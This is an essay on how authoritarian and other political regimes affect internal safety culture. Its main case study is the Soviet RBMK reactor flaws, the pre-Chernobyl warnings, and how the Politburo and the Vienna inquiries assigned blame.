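# How political regimes shape internal safety culture in high-risk technology development

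## What safety culture is and how a regime could affect it

Safety culture is the set of habits and priorities, in organisations and in people, that gives safety issues the attention their importance warrants. Nuclear experts coined the term in the 1980s, and specialists in other industries have since adopted it. Much of their writing is about managers, training and rules for reporting mistakes within an organisation. But every reactor, missile factory and research laboratory also operates under a government, whose officials decide who appoints the safety inspector and what happens to an engineer who contradicts a minister.

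One claim about authoritarian states is that they suppress internal safety concerns, meaning warnings about danger from people who work inside a programme, its ministry or its regulator. On this view, officials punish, block or hide the warnings, so that nobody voices them or nobody acts on them. A competing claim is that authoritarian states channel these concerns through an approved route to someone with power to act, usually without the public ever hearing of them. Which claim one accepts affects how one interprets the history of Soviet reactors and weapons, and what one expects of the companies now developing advanced AI in China.

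### The term and its definition

The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), an expert panel that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced the term "safety culture" in 1986, in its summary report on the review meeting that followed the Chernobyl accident. INSAG's 1991 report *Safety Culture*, usually cited as INSAG-4, first defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which establishes that nuclear plant safety issues, as an overriding priority, "receive the attention warranted by their significance". The definition covers structures as well as attitudes, and "overriding" means that safety comes before output when the two conflict.

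INSAG admitted that attitudes are hard to observe, so it proposed judging them by visible signs and attached a long appendix of questions. It also predicted that most organisations would respond to the exercise by saying "But this is what we do already".

INSAG asked governments to pass laws with clear safety objectives and to give regulators enough staff, money, power and freedom from undue interference. It also asked them to prevent bodies with less direct responsibility for nuclear safety from putting pressure on safety decisions, and to remove political obstacles to exchanging safety information with other countries. One question in the appendix is whether the regulator routinely publishes reports on important safety problems.

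Managers must not reward high output at the expense of safety. They should treat errors mainly as experience to learn from, and when they have to discipline someone, they should avoid giving staff a reason to hide mistakes. Two questions in the appendix apply well beyond nuclear power: whether junior staff can take a concern straight to the plant manager, and how a researcher can appeal if a first notification has no effect. Individuals should have a questioning attitude, work rigorously and prudently, and communicate, which includes reporting both routine and unusual results.

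INSAG-4 contains nothing about elections or newspapers, and the group that wrote it included Li Deping of China and V. A. Sidorenko of the Soviet Union. In principle, a one-party state could meet every item in it. The difficult item is an independent regulator, a safety authority that can stop work and does not answer to the body responsible for output, because the same party leadership usually has authority over both.

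A later INSAG report, the IAEA's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture* (2002), describes three stages of safety culture, the last of which raises a second difficulty. In the first, people comply with rules that others impose; in the second, the organisation sets its own safety goals; in the third, nearly everyone takes part and openly challenges poor practice. According to INSAG, the early improvements usually come from management orders. A command system can give such orders, but the third stage depends on people who will contradict a superior in front of colleagues. Staff are also good at spotting "mismatches between fine words and reality", so a policy statement alone will not persuade them that it is safe to speak up.

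### Authoritarian regimes differ

An authoritarian regime is a political system whose citizens cannot remove their rulers in free elections and whose government restricts the press, the courts and independent associations. Political scientists often define such regimes by elections alone, as Geddes, Wright and Frantz do in *How Dictatorships Work* (2018). The restrictions probably matter more for safety, because an engineer whose superiors ignore a warning can take it to a journalist, a judge or a professional society only where those outsiders are free to act on it.

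Autocracies vary widely. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They built on an earlier scheme that distinguishes rule by a dominant party, rule by the military as an institution, and personalist rule, in which neither a strong party nor a unified military constrains the dictator. They focus on how far the people around the leader can limit the leader's discretion.

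Whether a party or a single ruler holds power affects who can carry bad news upward. A ruling party contains ministries, committees and factions with different interests, so a designer whose ministry rejects a warning may find support in another. Personalist rulers tend to have removed the officials who could offer that support. In the Niskanen Center interview *Putin's War and Personalist Authoritarianism*, Erica Frantz attributes many of these rulers' unwise choices to their having purged anyone who might tell them the truth.

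Rulers also differ in how much autonomy they give professionals. Geddes and colleagues note that military governments may delegate decisions that need technical expertise to civilians, but the officers choose those civilians and can dismiss them, so the experts have influence only as long as the officers find them useful. They also note that small groups in dictatorships often settle matters informally, and the formal body then ratifies or carries out their decisions. A safety committee in such a system may therefore have no say in the decisions it formally approves.

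### Four steps and two sets of predictions

For a warning to be fully effective, someone must notice a hazard, someone must report it, someone with authority must act on it, and those responsible must disclose it to outsiders who face the same danger. The two claims lead to different expectations at most of these four steps.

| Step | If the regime suppresses concerns | If the regime channels concerns |
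|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Secrecy hides earlier faults from the people who run the equipment, and staff learn not to look | Specialists with clearance see good data and find hazards about as early as their foreign peers |
| Reporting | Few written warnings exist, and their authors lose posts, funds or liberty | Many written warnings exist in closed files, and authors who keep to the approved route keep their careers |
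| Acting | Superiors ignore or rewrite warnings, and the fault stays until an accident | Senior officials order changes, sometimes quickly, if the matter reaches someone who cares about it |
| Disclosing | The public hears nothing, and neither do other operators of the same equipment | The public hears nothing, but other operators receive an internal notice |

The public is uninformed in both columns, so a cover-up after an accident, though often the most vivid part of the story, gives almost no help in choosing between the claims. The useful evidence comes from the middle rows: whether warnings exist on paper, what happened to the people who signed them, and whether anyone with a budget changed the design. At the last step, the useful evidence is whether the staff of a sister plant learned of the fault.

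Both claims can be true of one country. A ministry may welcome a memo about a faulty valve but punish someone for writing one about the chief designer's favourite reactor. If democracies treat warnings the same way at the same steps, regime type explains less than either claim implies.

### What rulers know

The suppression claim draws on what political scientists call the dictator's dilemma, which is that a ruler with the power to punish cannot tell admiration from fear. Wintrobe (1998), in *The Dictator's Dilemma*, starts with the emperor Nero, who concluded that only the Greeks knew how to listen after their cities sent him every available prize for lyre playing. The more threatening a ruler is, the less people dare to say anything unwelcome, so the ruler knows less and has more reason to feel insecure.

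Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, modeled this formally and found that it holds only for some regimes. In the model, a popular ruler always receives public support. An unpopular ruler receives it with probability q, which rises with repression because people hide what they think. If r is the initial chance that the ruler is popular, public support raises that chance to r / (r + (1 − r)q). With r = 0.4, the chance rises to about 0.87 in a mild regime with q = 0.1, but only to about 0.45 in a harsh one with q = 0.8, where the ruler therefore learns almost nothing from the support.

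In the model, repression also makes security forces easier to mobilise, so very repressive rulers mobilise them whether or not a threat exists. The least repressive rulers can believe the applause and face no dilemma. At some intermediate levels of repression, a ruler who was unlikely to be popular to begin with risks trusting the applause and is sometimes wrong, as Nicolae Ceauşescu was in Bucharest in 1989.

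The same arithmetic applies to the claim that a plant is sound as to the claim that a ruler is popular. The more staff fear reporting a defect, the less the ministry can learn from a clean report. A ruler who distrusts the crowd can call out the police, but police cannot repair a reactor, so a minister who distrusts clean reports needs inspectors who do not depend on the plant's manager.

Some dictators see the problem and deliberately loosen control. Georgy Egorov, Sergei Guriev and Konstantin Sonin argue in *Why Resource-Poor Dictators Allow Freer Media* (2009) that a ruler needs to know which officials perform badly and can learn this from freer media. But the same media also inform citizens, who may then act together against the ruler. Oil revenue arrives even when officials are incompetent, so an oil-rich ruler gains less from a freer press and censors more. The three economists also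 found this pattern in data across countries. By extension, a government that badly needs its reactors or rockets to work has a reason to allow some criticism.

A regime may be able to get this information without a newspaper. Dimitrov's *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) compares communist Bulgaria with China and argues that such regimes can solve the dilemma. State security, the party and journalists who write confidential reports all gather information on popular discontent and pass it to decision makers. Communist leaders preferred channels that only insiders could see, because elections, protests and a freer press also inform the public. One such channel was *Neibu cankao* ("Internal Reference"), a Chinese bulletin for officials that carried reports on hunger and famine in the 1950s and early 1960s. This is close to a pure example of what the channelling claim describes.

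Good information did not save these regimes when they could not act on it. In 1983 the Stasi, the East German security ministry, correctly forecast that the peace movement and new environmental and human rights groups would become a political danger, but by 1989 it could do nothing about them. In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Dimitrov said the regimes were unable to act in 1989 because slower growth had left little money for concessions and people had lost much of their fear. *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* presents a formal model of a different obstacle to using information. In the model, repression raises the stakes for a dictator, who then prefers loyal subordinates to competent ones, and those who know better have no chance to stop a bad decision.

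All of this research concerns discontent or high policy, not technical faults such as a cracked pipe. A technical fault does not by itself threaten the ruler, so an engineer has less reason to lie about it than a citizen has to lie about loyalty. This favours channelling, but the advantage disappears when the fault embarrasses somebody powerful.

### An engineer's choice

A small illustration, with invented numbers, shows where a regime can intervene. Suppose an engineer reports a fault only if

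p × b > c

where p is the chance that someone heeds the report, b is the value the engineer places on the harm averted, and c is the penalty the engineer expects for reporting. Let b = 100 and p = 0.2, so that the left side equals 20. If the expected penalty is 10, the engineer reports. If it is 30, the engineer stays silent. Now leave the penalty at 30 and raise p to 0.4. The left side becomes 40, and the engineer reports again.

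A regime can therefore affect reporting through p, the chance that a report leads to action, as well as through c, the penalty for speaking up. Accounts of suppression usually focus on c, in the form of dismissal or arrest. A government that never punishes anyone can still produce silence if reports vanish into a ministry, because when p = 0 even a trivial c is enough to deter them. A harsh government can keep reports coming if it has a record of acting on them. Secrecy also lowers engineers' estimates of b, the harm a report could prevent, since an engineer who has never heard of the accident at a sister plant will underrate the danger.

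The formula leaves out the penalty an engineer may expect for keeping quiet where investigators look for culprits after every accident. If that expected penalty is 15, reporting is worth 20 + 15 = 35, which exceeds the 30 the engineer stands to lose by reporting, so the engineer writes the memo even at p = 0.2. Archives may therefore hold warnings whose authors mainly wanted a dated copy to protect themselves.

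Some evidence suggests that people complain less when they don't expect an answer. In Eastern Europe, the number of citizens' complaints to the authorities fell as the communist regimes approached collapse, although dissatisfaction was rising. Dimitrov found in the archives that officials at the time took the fall as a sign that people had lost trust and stopped expecting an answer. The parallel with safety reporting is loose, because requesting housing or unpaid wages carries less risk than reporting that a ministry's reactor is unsafe.

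### Other explanations, and the missing files

Some causes of silence about danger have little to do with the type of political regime. Military secrecy, for example, restricts who may know of a hazard under any government. A fair comparison for a Soviet bomb plant is therefore an American or British bomb plant of the same years, rather than a Western power station.

Production pressure, meaning pressure to meet a plan, deadline or release date that competes with safety, can also affect safety culture, and it is common in democracies. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reviews well-known disasters, including Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and concludes that people knew about the hazards beforehand but failed to act for organisational, political and economic reasons. According to the paper, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities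 around a new flight subsystem on the 737 MAX. The paper also finds cultures of "no bad news" and permanent rush in today's information technology sector, and extends the warning to AI.

A poor government may know that a plant needs better equipment but be unable to pay for it. At the acting step this looks like indifference, and only the budget papers may show the difference. Immature technology causes trouble at an earlier step, because in the first years of any field nobody in any country has yet noticed some of the hazards. It therefore makes sense to compare programmes of similar age.

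Secrecy and production pressure partly depend on regime type. A government without a free press can classify more, and under a central plan a missed deadline can become a political offence. An analyst who excludes everything due to secrecy or production pressure therefore also excludes part of the regime's effect. A better test is whether secrecy and deadlines do more damage where nobody outside the hierarchy can object.

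The evidence is also lopsided. Party and security archives in Eastern Europe opened after communism collapsed, while Dimitrov had to search libraries in the United States, China and Hong Kong for comparable Chinese material. Geddes and colleagues point out that dictatorships publish less than democracies and that some of what they publish may be deliberately false. Historians thus know most about regimes that failed, and within those regimes about the accidents that led to an inquiry. When a ministry quietly heeded a warning and no accident followed, the only record may be a memo that nobody has looked for, which makes channelling look rarer than it was. But engineers who decided to say nothing left no memo at all, so even a large file of warnings doesn't show how many people kept quiet.

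## What was known about the Chernobyl reactor before 1986

The Soviet files on the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, contain many warnings from people inside the programme. Nikolai Steinberg, a former chief engineer at Chernobyl, reviewed the files in 1990 and 1991 as chairman of a commission of the Soviet nuclear regulator. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG) attached the commission's report to *The Chernobyl Accident* (IAEA, 1992), which revised INSAG's first account of the accident. That first account had relied on Soviet statements that mostly blamed the operators. The warnings concern two dangerous faults in the reactor's design.

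### Steam that raised the power

An RBMK is a stack of graphite 7 metres high and nearly 12 metres across, with some 1,700 vertical tubes running through it. The tubes hold uranium fuel, and water flows up through them and boils into steam that drives the turbines. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases neutrons that can split other nuclei, and the graphite slows these neutrons, which makes them more likely to do so. The water carries away heat but also absorbs some neutrons. Steam is much less dense and absorbs far fewer, so when more of the water boils, more neutrons survive, the power rises, and the extra heat boils more water. In the Los Angeles Times' *Chernobyl Design Flaws Made Accident Worse, Soviet Report Concedes*, an analyst associated with the IAEA compared the effect to "removing the control rods".

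Engineers call the steam bubbles voids. The void coefficient is the change in reactivity for each additional per cent of void. Reactivity is (k − 1) / k, where k is the number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction divided by the number in the previous generation. Power is steady when reactivity is zero. If the void coefficient is positive, more steam raises reactivity.

Almost all neutrons leave the nucleus at the moment it splits, but a small fraction, written β (beta), come seconds later from the decay of the fragments. While reactivity is between zero and β, the chain reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so the power usually climbs slowly enough for people and motors to respond. The immediate neutrons can keep the reaction going alone once k × (1 − β) = 1, which rearranges to

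(k − 1) / k = β

One beta is therefore the threshold for a runaway. INSAG reported that losing all the coolant would add 4 to 5 beta in an RBMK under steady refuelling. That is a reactivity of 0.02 to 0.025, so beta was about 0.005. Suppose reactivity reaches only two beta, or 0.01, and a generation of neutrons lasts a thousandth of a second, a round figure for a large graphite reactor. The immediate neutrons then increase by about 0.5 per cent per generation. After 1,000 generations, or one second, the power has grown by a factor of 1.005^1,000, or nearly 150.

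The designers stated in their documents that the void coefficient was negative, both at first and in steady operation. They were right about fresh fuel, but a new core contained around 200 extra absorbers, and the coefficient rose as staff removed them while the fuel burned up. At Leningrad unit 1, the first RBMK, which started up in 1973, the measured effect rose from −0.22 beta with 211 absorbers in place to +5.1 beta with 32. At Chernobyl unit 2 it reached +5.3 beta. The values were this high because the designers wanted to get as much energy as possible out of each load of fuel.

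The designers had also calculated that if a main cooling pipe burst, reactivity would rise to +2 beta and then fall below zero as the tubes emptied, shutting the reactor down. Later calculations, starting in 1980, gave +5 beta and no shutdown. According to the commission, nobody had calculated the coefficient below half power.

### Rods that could start a surge

Operators stop a reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into the core. In the RBMK, a length of graphite hung below the absorbing part of each rod to keep water from filling the channel and absorbing neutrons when the rod was raised. When the rod was fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water below it. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so during the first few seconds of the 18-second insertion, the rod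 could raise reactivity at the bottom of the core.

The danger depended on how many rods were already partly in the core, which operators expressed as an equivalent number of rods called the operating reactivity margin. The commission, citing studies made after the accident, reported that the shutdown system reduced reactivity strongly when the margin was about 30 rods. With a margin of about 15, it removed less than one beta of reactivity in the first six seconds, and with a margin of 7 it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

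This weakness was less severe in the first draft of the design, in 1965. Its absorbers were 7 metres long and covered the whole height of the core, but the designers shortened most of them to 6 metres in the next version and to 5 in the last.

### Two ministries and a regulator

The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, a secret ministry that also made nuclear weapons, was responsible for the reactor. Two of its institutes did most of the work. The Kurchatov Institute was the scientific manager, and NIKIET, led by Nikolai Dollezhal, was the chief designer. In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, Steinberg called the ministry's achievements unique but blamed its arrogance on "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition".

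The civilian Ministry of Power built and ran most of the plants, though the secret ministry itself ran the one at Leningrad. In 1967 the Ministry of Power had designs for three types of reactor at Chernobyl, and its planners rated the RBMK worst on engineering and economic grounds. The two ministries first chose a gas-cooled reactor, then switched to the RBMK in June 1969 because the equipment was easier to get.

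Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the secret ministry, so the builder was in effect inspecting itself. The rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and have the regulator authorise it. The designers of Chernobyl units 3 and 4 listed none, and the regulator approved their safety report in May 1975. Because there were officially no violations, nobody had to devise measures to compensate for them.

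The regulator then became a separate state committee, but its leaders interpreted their powers narrowly. The National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986) contains working notes from a meeting where the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling body, discussed the accident. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led the government commission on the accident, complained at the meeting that the regulator supervised only the nuclear parts of a plant. Another agency inspected the pressurised pipes, and the Ministry of Power's own inspectorate checked the generators. One of the regulator's leaders was V. A. Sidorenko, who later helped to write INSAG-4. By the commission's reading of the rules, plant managers did not need the regulator's approval for a test like the one that ended in the explosion.

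### The accident at Leningrad in 1975

The first serious warning came from an accident at unit 1 of the Leningrad nuclear power plant on 30 November 1975. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)* (Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina, 2024) reconstructs it mainly from the memoirs of people who worked at the plant. In the early hours, the shift was taking one of two turbines out of service when an operator disconnected the wrong one, and the reactor shut down automatically. Xenon, a gas that absorbs neutrons, builds up in the fuel after a shutdown, so the operators had to restart quickly or leave the reactor idle for a day or two.

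The crew restarted the reactor and pulled out almost all the control rods to overcome the xenon, which took the reactivity margin below the permitted minimum. Only the region around tube 13-33 came back to power, and the fuel there overheated. The tube burst, and staff later removed nearly a hundred damaged fuel assemblies. Estimates of the radioactivity released run from 137,000 to 1.5 million curies. V. Abakumov, an engineer on the shift, recalled that the crew broke the rules to save their bonus and that such breaches were normal at the plant.

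The secret ministry investigated the accident as an internal matter. Engineers from the Ministry of Power were about to start up the same type of reactor at Kursk and Chernobyl, but they could not take part in the investigation or read the papers. Borec recalled in *Jak jsme připravovali výbuch Černobylu* ("How we prepared the Chernobyl explosion", 2005), a Czech version of his memoir, that a group from Chernobyl was training at Leningrad that month. According to Yusov and colleagues, Borec went to the control room the day after the accident but could not see the shift log, because the director had forbidden staff to share such information with Ministry of Power employees.

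The official cause was a manufacturing defect in the tube. The director, the chief engineer, the heads of the design institutes and the shift all received reprimands. On 1 December, one day after the accident, the Council of Ministers approved the technical design of Chernobyl units 3 and 4.

Accounts differ on what the public was told. Yusov and colleagues write that the plant released the radioactivity over the town without any notice. Digges, in *The curious, secretive case of the Kursk II nuclear power plant*, mentions radio and television announcements telling residents to stay indoors, and adds that the details of the accident are still classified.

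Specialists in the ministry did not rely on the official cause of the accident. In May 1976, a ministry commission formed after the accident recorded that safety depended on a shutdown system fast enough to counter the reactivity from sudden steam. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster system. The commission recommended that Kurchatov and NIKIET check whether the existing shutdown system was adequate and speed up their analysis. Steinberg's commission found that the 1976 recommendations had still not been carried out fifteen years later.

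The ministry did move to slightly richer fuel, add automatic controls for separate regions of the core, and set a minimum margin of 15 control rods. These changes made it easier to keep power even across the core. But as the richer fuel burned up, the void effect climbed back towards +5 beta, and the control rods still took 18 seconds to insert fully.

Chernobyl received the 15-rod minimum without an explanation of why it was urgent. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the 1986 test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff at all RBMK plants understood it as a rule for controlling the distribution of power. Dyatlov had an interest in defending the operators, but the commission found the same explanation in the operating procedures. Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's former director, told the Politburo, "I did not know why there were restrictions", and said the plant's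 staff had not known about the Leningrad accident either.

### The rod measurements of 1983

In November and December 1983, physicists measured the rod effect directly while starting up two new reactors, Ignalina unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The startup commissions proposed a limit on how far operators could raise the rods and a new rod design without the column of water below the graphite.

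The Kurchatov Institute described the effect as extremely dangerous and gave a realistic example. If one turbine switched off and power fell by half, xenon would reduce the margin, and an emergency shutdown might then add reactivity. The institute expected that a more thorough analysis would "reveal other dangerous situations".

NIKIET may have suspected the fault earlier. In February 1977 it proposed that an emergency signal should also send short absorbers into the bottom of the core, which Steinberg's commission describes as a way to offset the surge from the rods. Most units, including Chernobyl 4, never received this change. NIKIET also noted in a 1980 study that a low margin made nearly all the reactivity coefficients more positive, and that low power could severely distort the power distribution.

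In 1984 the chief designer sent a letter to other organisations and every RBMK plant, announcing a plan to allow no more than 150 fully raised rods and to keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. This is the kind of internal notice that the channelling claim predicts. But nobody added the limit to the operating procedures, and NIKIET did not change the rods. INSAG wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten", and that many people seem to have believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

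The limit was also too weak. The commission calculated that a reactor could have met it with a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, far below the existing minimum of 15.

On 28 December 1984, the Interdepartmental Science and Technology Council, which advised on nuclear power, approved proposals to bring the existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety standards. But the experts who prepared the proposals ignored some of the reactor characteristics that turned out to matter in the 1986 accident.

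### Volkov's letters

Vladimir Volkov led the Kurchatov Institute's research group on the reliability and safety of RBMK plants. The letters from him that the commission cites date from after the explosion, although popular accounts often say he warned of the faults beforehand in vain. He wrote to Anatoly Aleksandrov, the institute's director, on 1 May 1986 and to the country's leaders on 9 May. He attributed the accident to the design of the core and a poor understanding of its physics, and named both the defective rods and the large void coefficient.

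Volkov probably understood both faults beforehand, since five days is very little time to work them out from nothing. The institute's papers from 1976 and the Ignalina period also suggest this. These letters cannot establish whether he had personally warned anyone, but the institutional warnings are much better documented.

### The missing knowledge on the night of the accident

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Chernobyl unit 4 were shutting it down for maintenance and wanted to test whether a slowing turbine could power the pumps. The grid controller in Kiev made them wait for nine hours. At 00:28 the power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30, and they brought it back to 200 by withdrawing more control rods to offset the xenon. This reduced the reactivity margin to about 8 rods, but the operators did not have this figure. Specialists calculated it from a magnetic tape after the accident.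 The control room had no gauge or low-level alarm for the margin, and no rule prohibited running at 200 megawatts. The test began at 01:23:04, and for about half a minute the instruments showed nothing that required action. At 01:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for a reason the commission could not establish. Three seconds later alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast, and six seconds after that another signal indicated a burst fuel tube. The operators knew that a low margin was against the rules, but nobody had told them that it could make pressing the shutdown button dangerous.

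Better information might not have been enough to prevent the accident. INSAG criticised the operators for improvising changes to the test, and the commission found that they had also run the reactor below the 15-rod minimum for hours on the morning of 25 April, probably on purpose. Dyatlov disputed this because the computer had left 12 automatic rods out of its count. Still, people are more likely to break a rule they think only keeps the power even than one they know prevents an explosion.

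### Fear, lost messages and cost

Specialists warned about the reactor in writing before 1986, which suggests that fear had not silenced them. The Kurchatov Institute asked for a faster shutdown system in 1976, the startup commissions proposed remedies in 1983, and the chief designer told every plant about a fault in NIKIET's own reactor. Steinberg's commission mentions no reprisals against any of them, but its inquiry was technical and it was not looking for any. Dollezhal had also objected to building nuclear plants close to cities. The leaders of both ministries thought these warnings unfounded, but in July 1986 the minister of Medium Machine Building still praised Dollezhal to the Politburo as "an experienced person".

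Fear is easier to find among the people who ran the reactors, who mostly feared missing production targets. Shcherbina told the Politburo that Chernobyl's director received double salary for meeting the electricity quota and that other employees' pay also depended on output. After a fuel channel ruptured at Chernobyl unit 1 in September 1982, the chief engineer lost his post even though investigators did not establish the cause. Anyone at the plant who saw that had a reason to keep the reactor running and say little about odd readings.

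The operators' ignorance fits the other reading, that people gave warnings but these were lost between organisations. At the Politburo meeting, Andrei Gromyko asked which agency made the final decisions about accidents at nuclear plants. Shcherbina named several bodies, including an interagency council, two ministries, the Council of Ministers and a state commission. The secret ministry's first deputy minister answered "This is not our station" when Mikhail Gorbachev asked who was responsible for 104 failures at Chernobyl.

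Secrecy widened these gaps. After the Leningrad accident, the ministry withheld the findings from engineers who were about to run the same type of reactor, and an order from the director stopped Borec from taking them back to his own plant. This was suppression, even though it didn't require punishing any scientist. The 1984 notice did pass from one ministry to the other, but it failed because nobody made sure that the plants followed up on it.

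Reports of other problems could reach the party leadership. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) lists a February 1979 KGB report to the party's Central Committee on shortcomings in the plant's construction. A report from the party's machine-building department followed in March. An informer on a building site can see bad concrete, but only specialists could assess the void coefficient, and most of those worked for the ministry that had designed the reactor. The council that reviewed nuclear safety was little more independent. Its chairman in 1986, Aleksandrov, also directed the institute responsible for the reactor's physics.

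NIKIET had the measurements and the authority to change the design of the rods, so lost messages cannot explain why they stayed the same. The commission attributed this partly to ignorance. Soviet computers were out of date, adequate three-dimensional models of the core appeared only shortly before the accident, and the designers never calculated how bad the consequences could be. Dyatlov also thought the designers did not clearly understand the danger, because their inaction would otherwise be hard to explain.

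Soviet nuclear specialists knew enough about the RBMK, the type of reactor used at Chernobyl, to act before 1986. Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute told the Politburo that its weak spot "has been known for 15 years", which is since before the first RBMK started up. Steinberg's explanation for the inaction is that economics always won over safety. The Soviet Union wanted nuclear power quickly so that it could export more oil and gas. Its factories could easily make the parts for an RBMK, but they could not mass-produce the steel vessels that the rival pressurised-water reactor needed.

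The speed of the repairs supports Steinberg. Less than a month and a half after the explosion, officials announced 30 extra absorbers for each core, a minimum margin of 30 rods instead of 15, and a new upper stop that kept the rods 1.2 metres inside the core. Specialists had been proposing limits on raising the rods since 1983. Shcherbina warned the Politburo that the safety measures would "lower the economic numbers" of the reactors.

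## How the Chernobyl inquiries assigned blame

Soviet specialists worked out the main physical causes of the Chernobyl accident in about two months, but official bodies took six years to agree on an account that reflected those causes. In that time, two Soviet commissions, a criminal court and an international panel judged who was at fault.

### The Politburo session of July 1986

The government commission under Boris Shcherbina made the first judgement. It had reports from the institutes and several expert groups, and in June it had recovered most of the recording tapes from the damaged unit. According to the record published by the National Security Archive, Shcherbina told the Politburo on 3 July that the operators had broken the rules and that the reactor had serious design flaws. He said these causes were "not equivalent" and put the operators' mistakes first.

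Shcherbina was still frank about the reactor. The void coefficient was twice what the designers had projected, and the control rods could strengthen the effect of the steam as they began to enter the core. A group of experts had found the reactor incompatible with modern safety requirements. Shcherbina held both ministries, the designers and the Kurchatov Institute responsible, criticised the regulator, and proposed building no RBMKs beyond the six already under construction.

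Efim Slavsky, the minister of Medium Machine Building, called the accident a "hand-made explosion" and defended the reactor as durable and good. His deputy, Meshkov, insisted that the reactor was safe if staff followed the rules. Gorbachev replied that the ministry had been saying this for 30 years, and accused Meshkov of trying to hide obvious facts. In the National Security Archive excerpts, Legasov accepted personal blame for failing to monitor the reactor but denied that it was "a bad machine".

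*Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (1986), by Anatoly Chernyaev, an aide to Gorbachev, records a Politburo member asking Shasharin, the deputy minister of power in charge of nuclear plants, whether he had already known that the reactor was unreliable. "Yes, but you will not find it in the papers," Shasharin answered, adding that Aleksandrov and the Academy of Sciences had resisted. Shasharin was about to receive a reprimand and had reason to spread the blame. But if his answer was true, some officials kept their doubts out of the files, and more people were worried than the surviving memos show.

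Chernyaev's notes also record Gorbachev's account of reprisals against Dollezhal. Gorbachev said that officials gagged Dollezhal after a party journal published his objection to nuclear plants near cities, and humiliated him in front of foreign journalists at a press conference. The institute staff who described the rod fault in internal papers seem to have escaped such treatment, which fits the channelling claim. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute may be an exception. Dyatlov wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that only Volkov spoke out about the void effect, and that the authorities quickly got rid of him with a disability pension.

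Gorbachev concluded that the staff were to blame for the accident, but that its scale was "due to the design of the reactor". He proposed expelling Bryukhanov, the plant's director, from the party, and dismissing the head of the regulator and a deputy director of the design institute. But he proposed only telling Slavsky and Aleksandrov, the most powerful men involved, that they were at fault.

### What the Soviet delegation said in Vienna

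The Soviet Union had agreed to explain the accident to the IAEA in August. At the July session the minister of power, Majorets, pointed out that foreign scientists had already modelled it, and asked whether the government should now "present lies to the IAEA". Gorbachev answered that it should inform the agency and the world honestly and keep only military matters secret. He also told his colleagues not to hurry to publish anything about the session. When the Politburo issued a public statement later that month, at least one foreign newspaper, New Zealand's The Press, led with the operators' errors in *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* (1986).

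At the meeting in Vienna from 25 to 29 August, Legasov presented the Soviet account, which attributed the accident to an extremely improbable combination of rule violations. The table compares this account with what Shcherbina had told the Politburo eight weeks earlier.

| Subject | Politburo, July 1986 | Vienna, August 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | Operators' errors, made far worse by design flaws | Violations by operators and by those who authorised the test |
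| Void coefficient | Twice as high as the designers had projected | A dangerous condition that the operators had inadvertently set up |
| Control rods | Could make matters worse as they entered the core | No mention of this effect |
| Running below 700 megawatts | Forbidden by a new rule, made after the accident | Already forbidden at the time, according to oral statements by Soviet experts |
| Future of the RBMK | Start no new ones, because the type is potentially dangerous | A list of technical improvements |

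Steinberg believes that the Politburo mainly blamed the designers and that the delegation then gave the world a different account. The minutes, which he had not seen when he wrote his commission's report, show a smaller difference between the two accounts, because Shcherbina, like the delegation, blamed the operators first. The delegation departed most seriously from the private account by leaving out the control rods and accusing the operators of breaking a rule that did not yet exist.

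The Kurchatov Institute, which prepared the report for Vienna, knew about the rods' role when the report omitted it. Steinberg told Nuclear Engineering International that the institute examined 13 possible scenarios in May and June 1986 and found that only one worked, in which the descending rods added reactivity and the steam effect then multiplied the surge. He said he still did not understand why the people who knew first had presented a different version. He could only assume that the managers of Medium Machine Building had persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

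Witnesses disagree about how open one member of the delegation, Armen Abagyan, was in Vienna. Abagyan directed the power ministry's institute for nuclear plant operations. Steinberg said that Abagyan had identified the causes in May and did not hide his view in Vienna. Dyatlov wrote that Abagyan and Legasov both failed to report the rod effect. Abagyan may have spoken openly in private, but according to the IAEA, Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect at another Vienna conference, in the autumn of 1987.

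### Why foreign experts accepted the account

INSAG based its first report, INSAG-1, on the Soviet presentation and a week of discussions with the delegation. Its members later admitted that they had found the Soviet explanation plausible and "made no attempt to generate alternative scenarios". They knew it rested on a computer model that Soviet scientists had adjusted to fit sparse and inaccurate data from the plant. They also lacked the evidence to compare the alleged violations with the actual rules. INSAG-1 warned that it would be surprising if a report written so quickly proved correct in every detail.

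The Soviet account was also convincing because much of it was true and unflattering. The Los Angeles Times reported that the 382-page document described the void effect and listed changes to the remaining reactors, including longer control rods and richer fuel. An American industry representative quoted in Time's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* called it "quite frank and quite forthcoming". Because the delegation had admitted one design fault, experts who had expected secrecy had little reason to suspect that it was concealing another.

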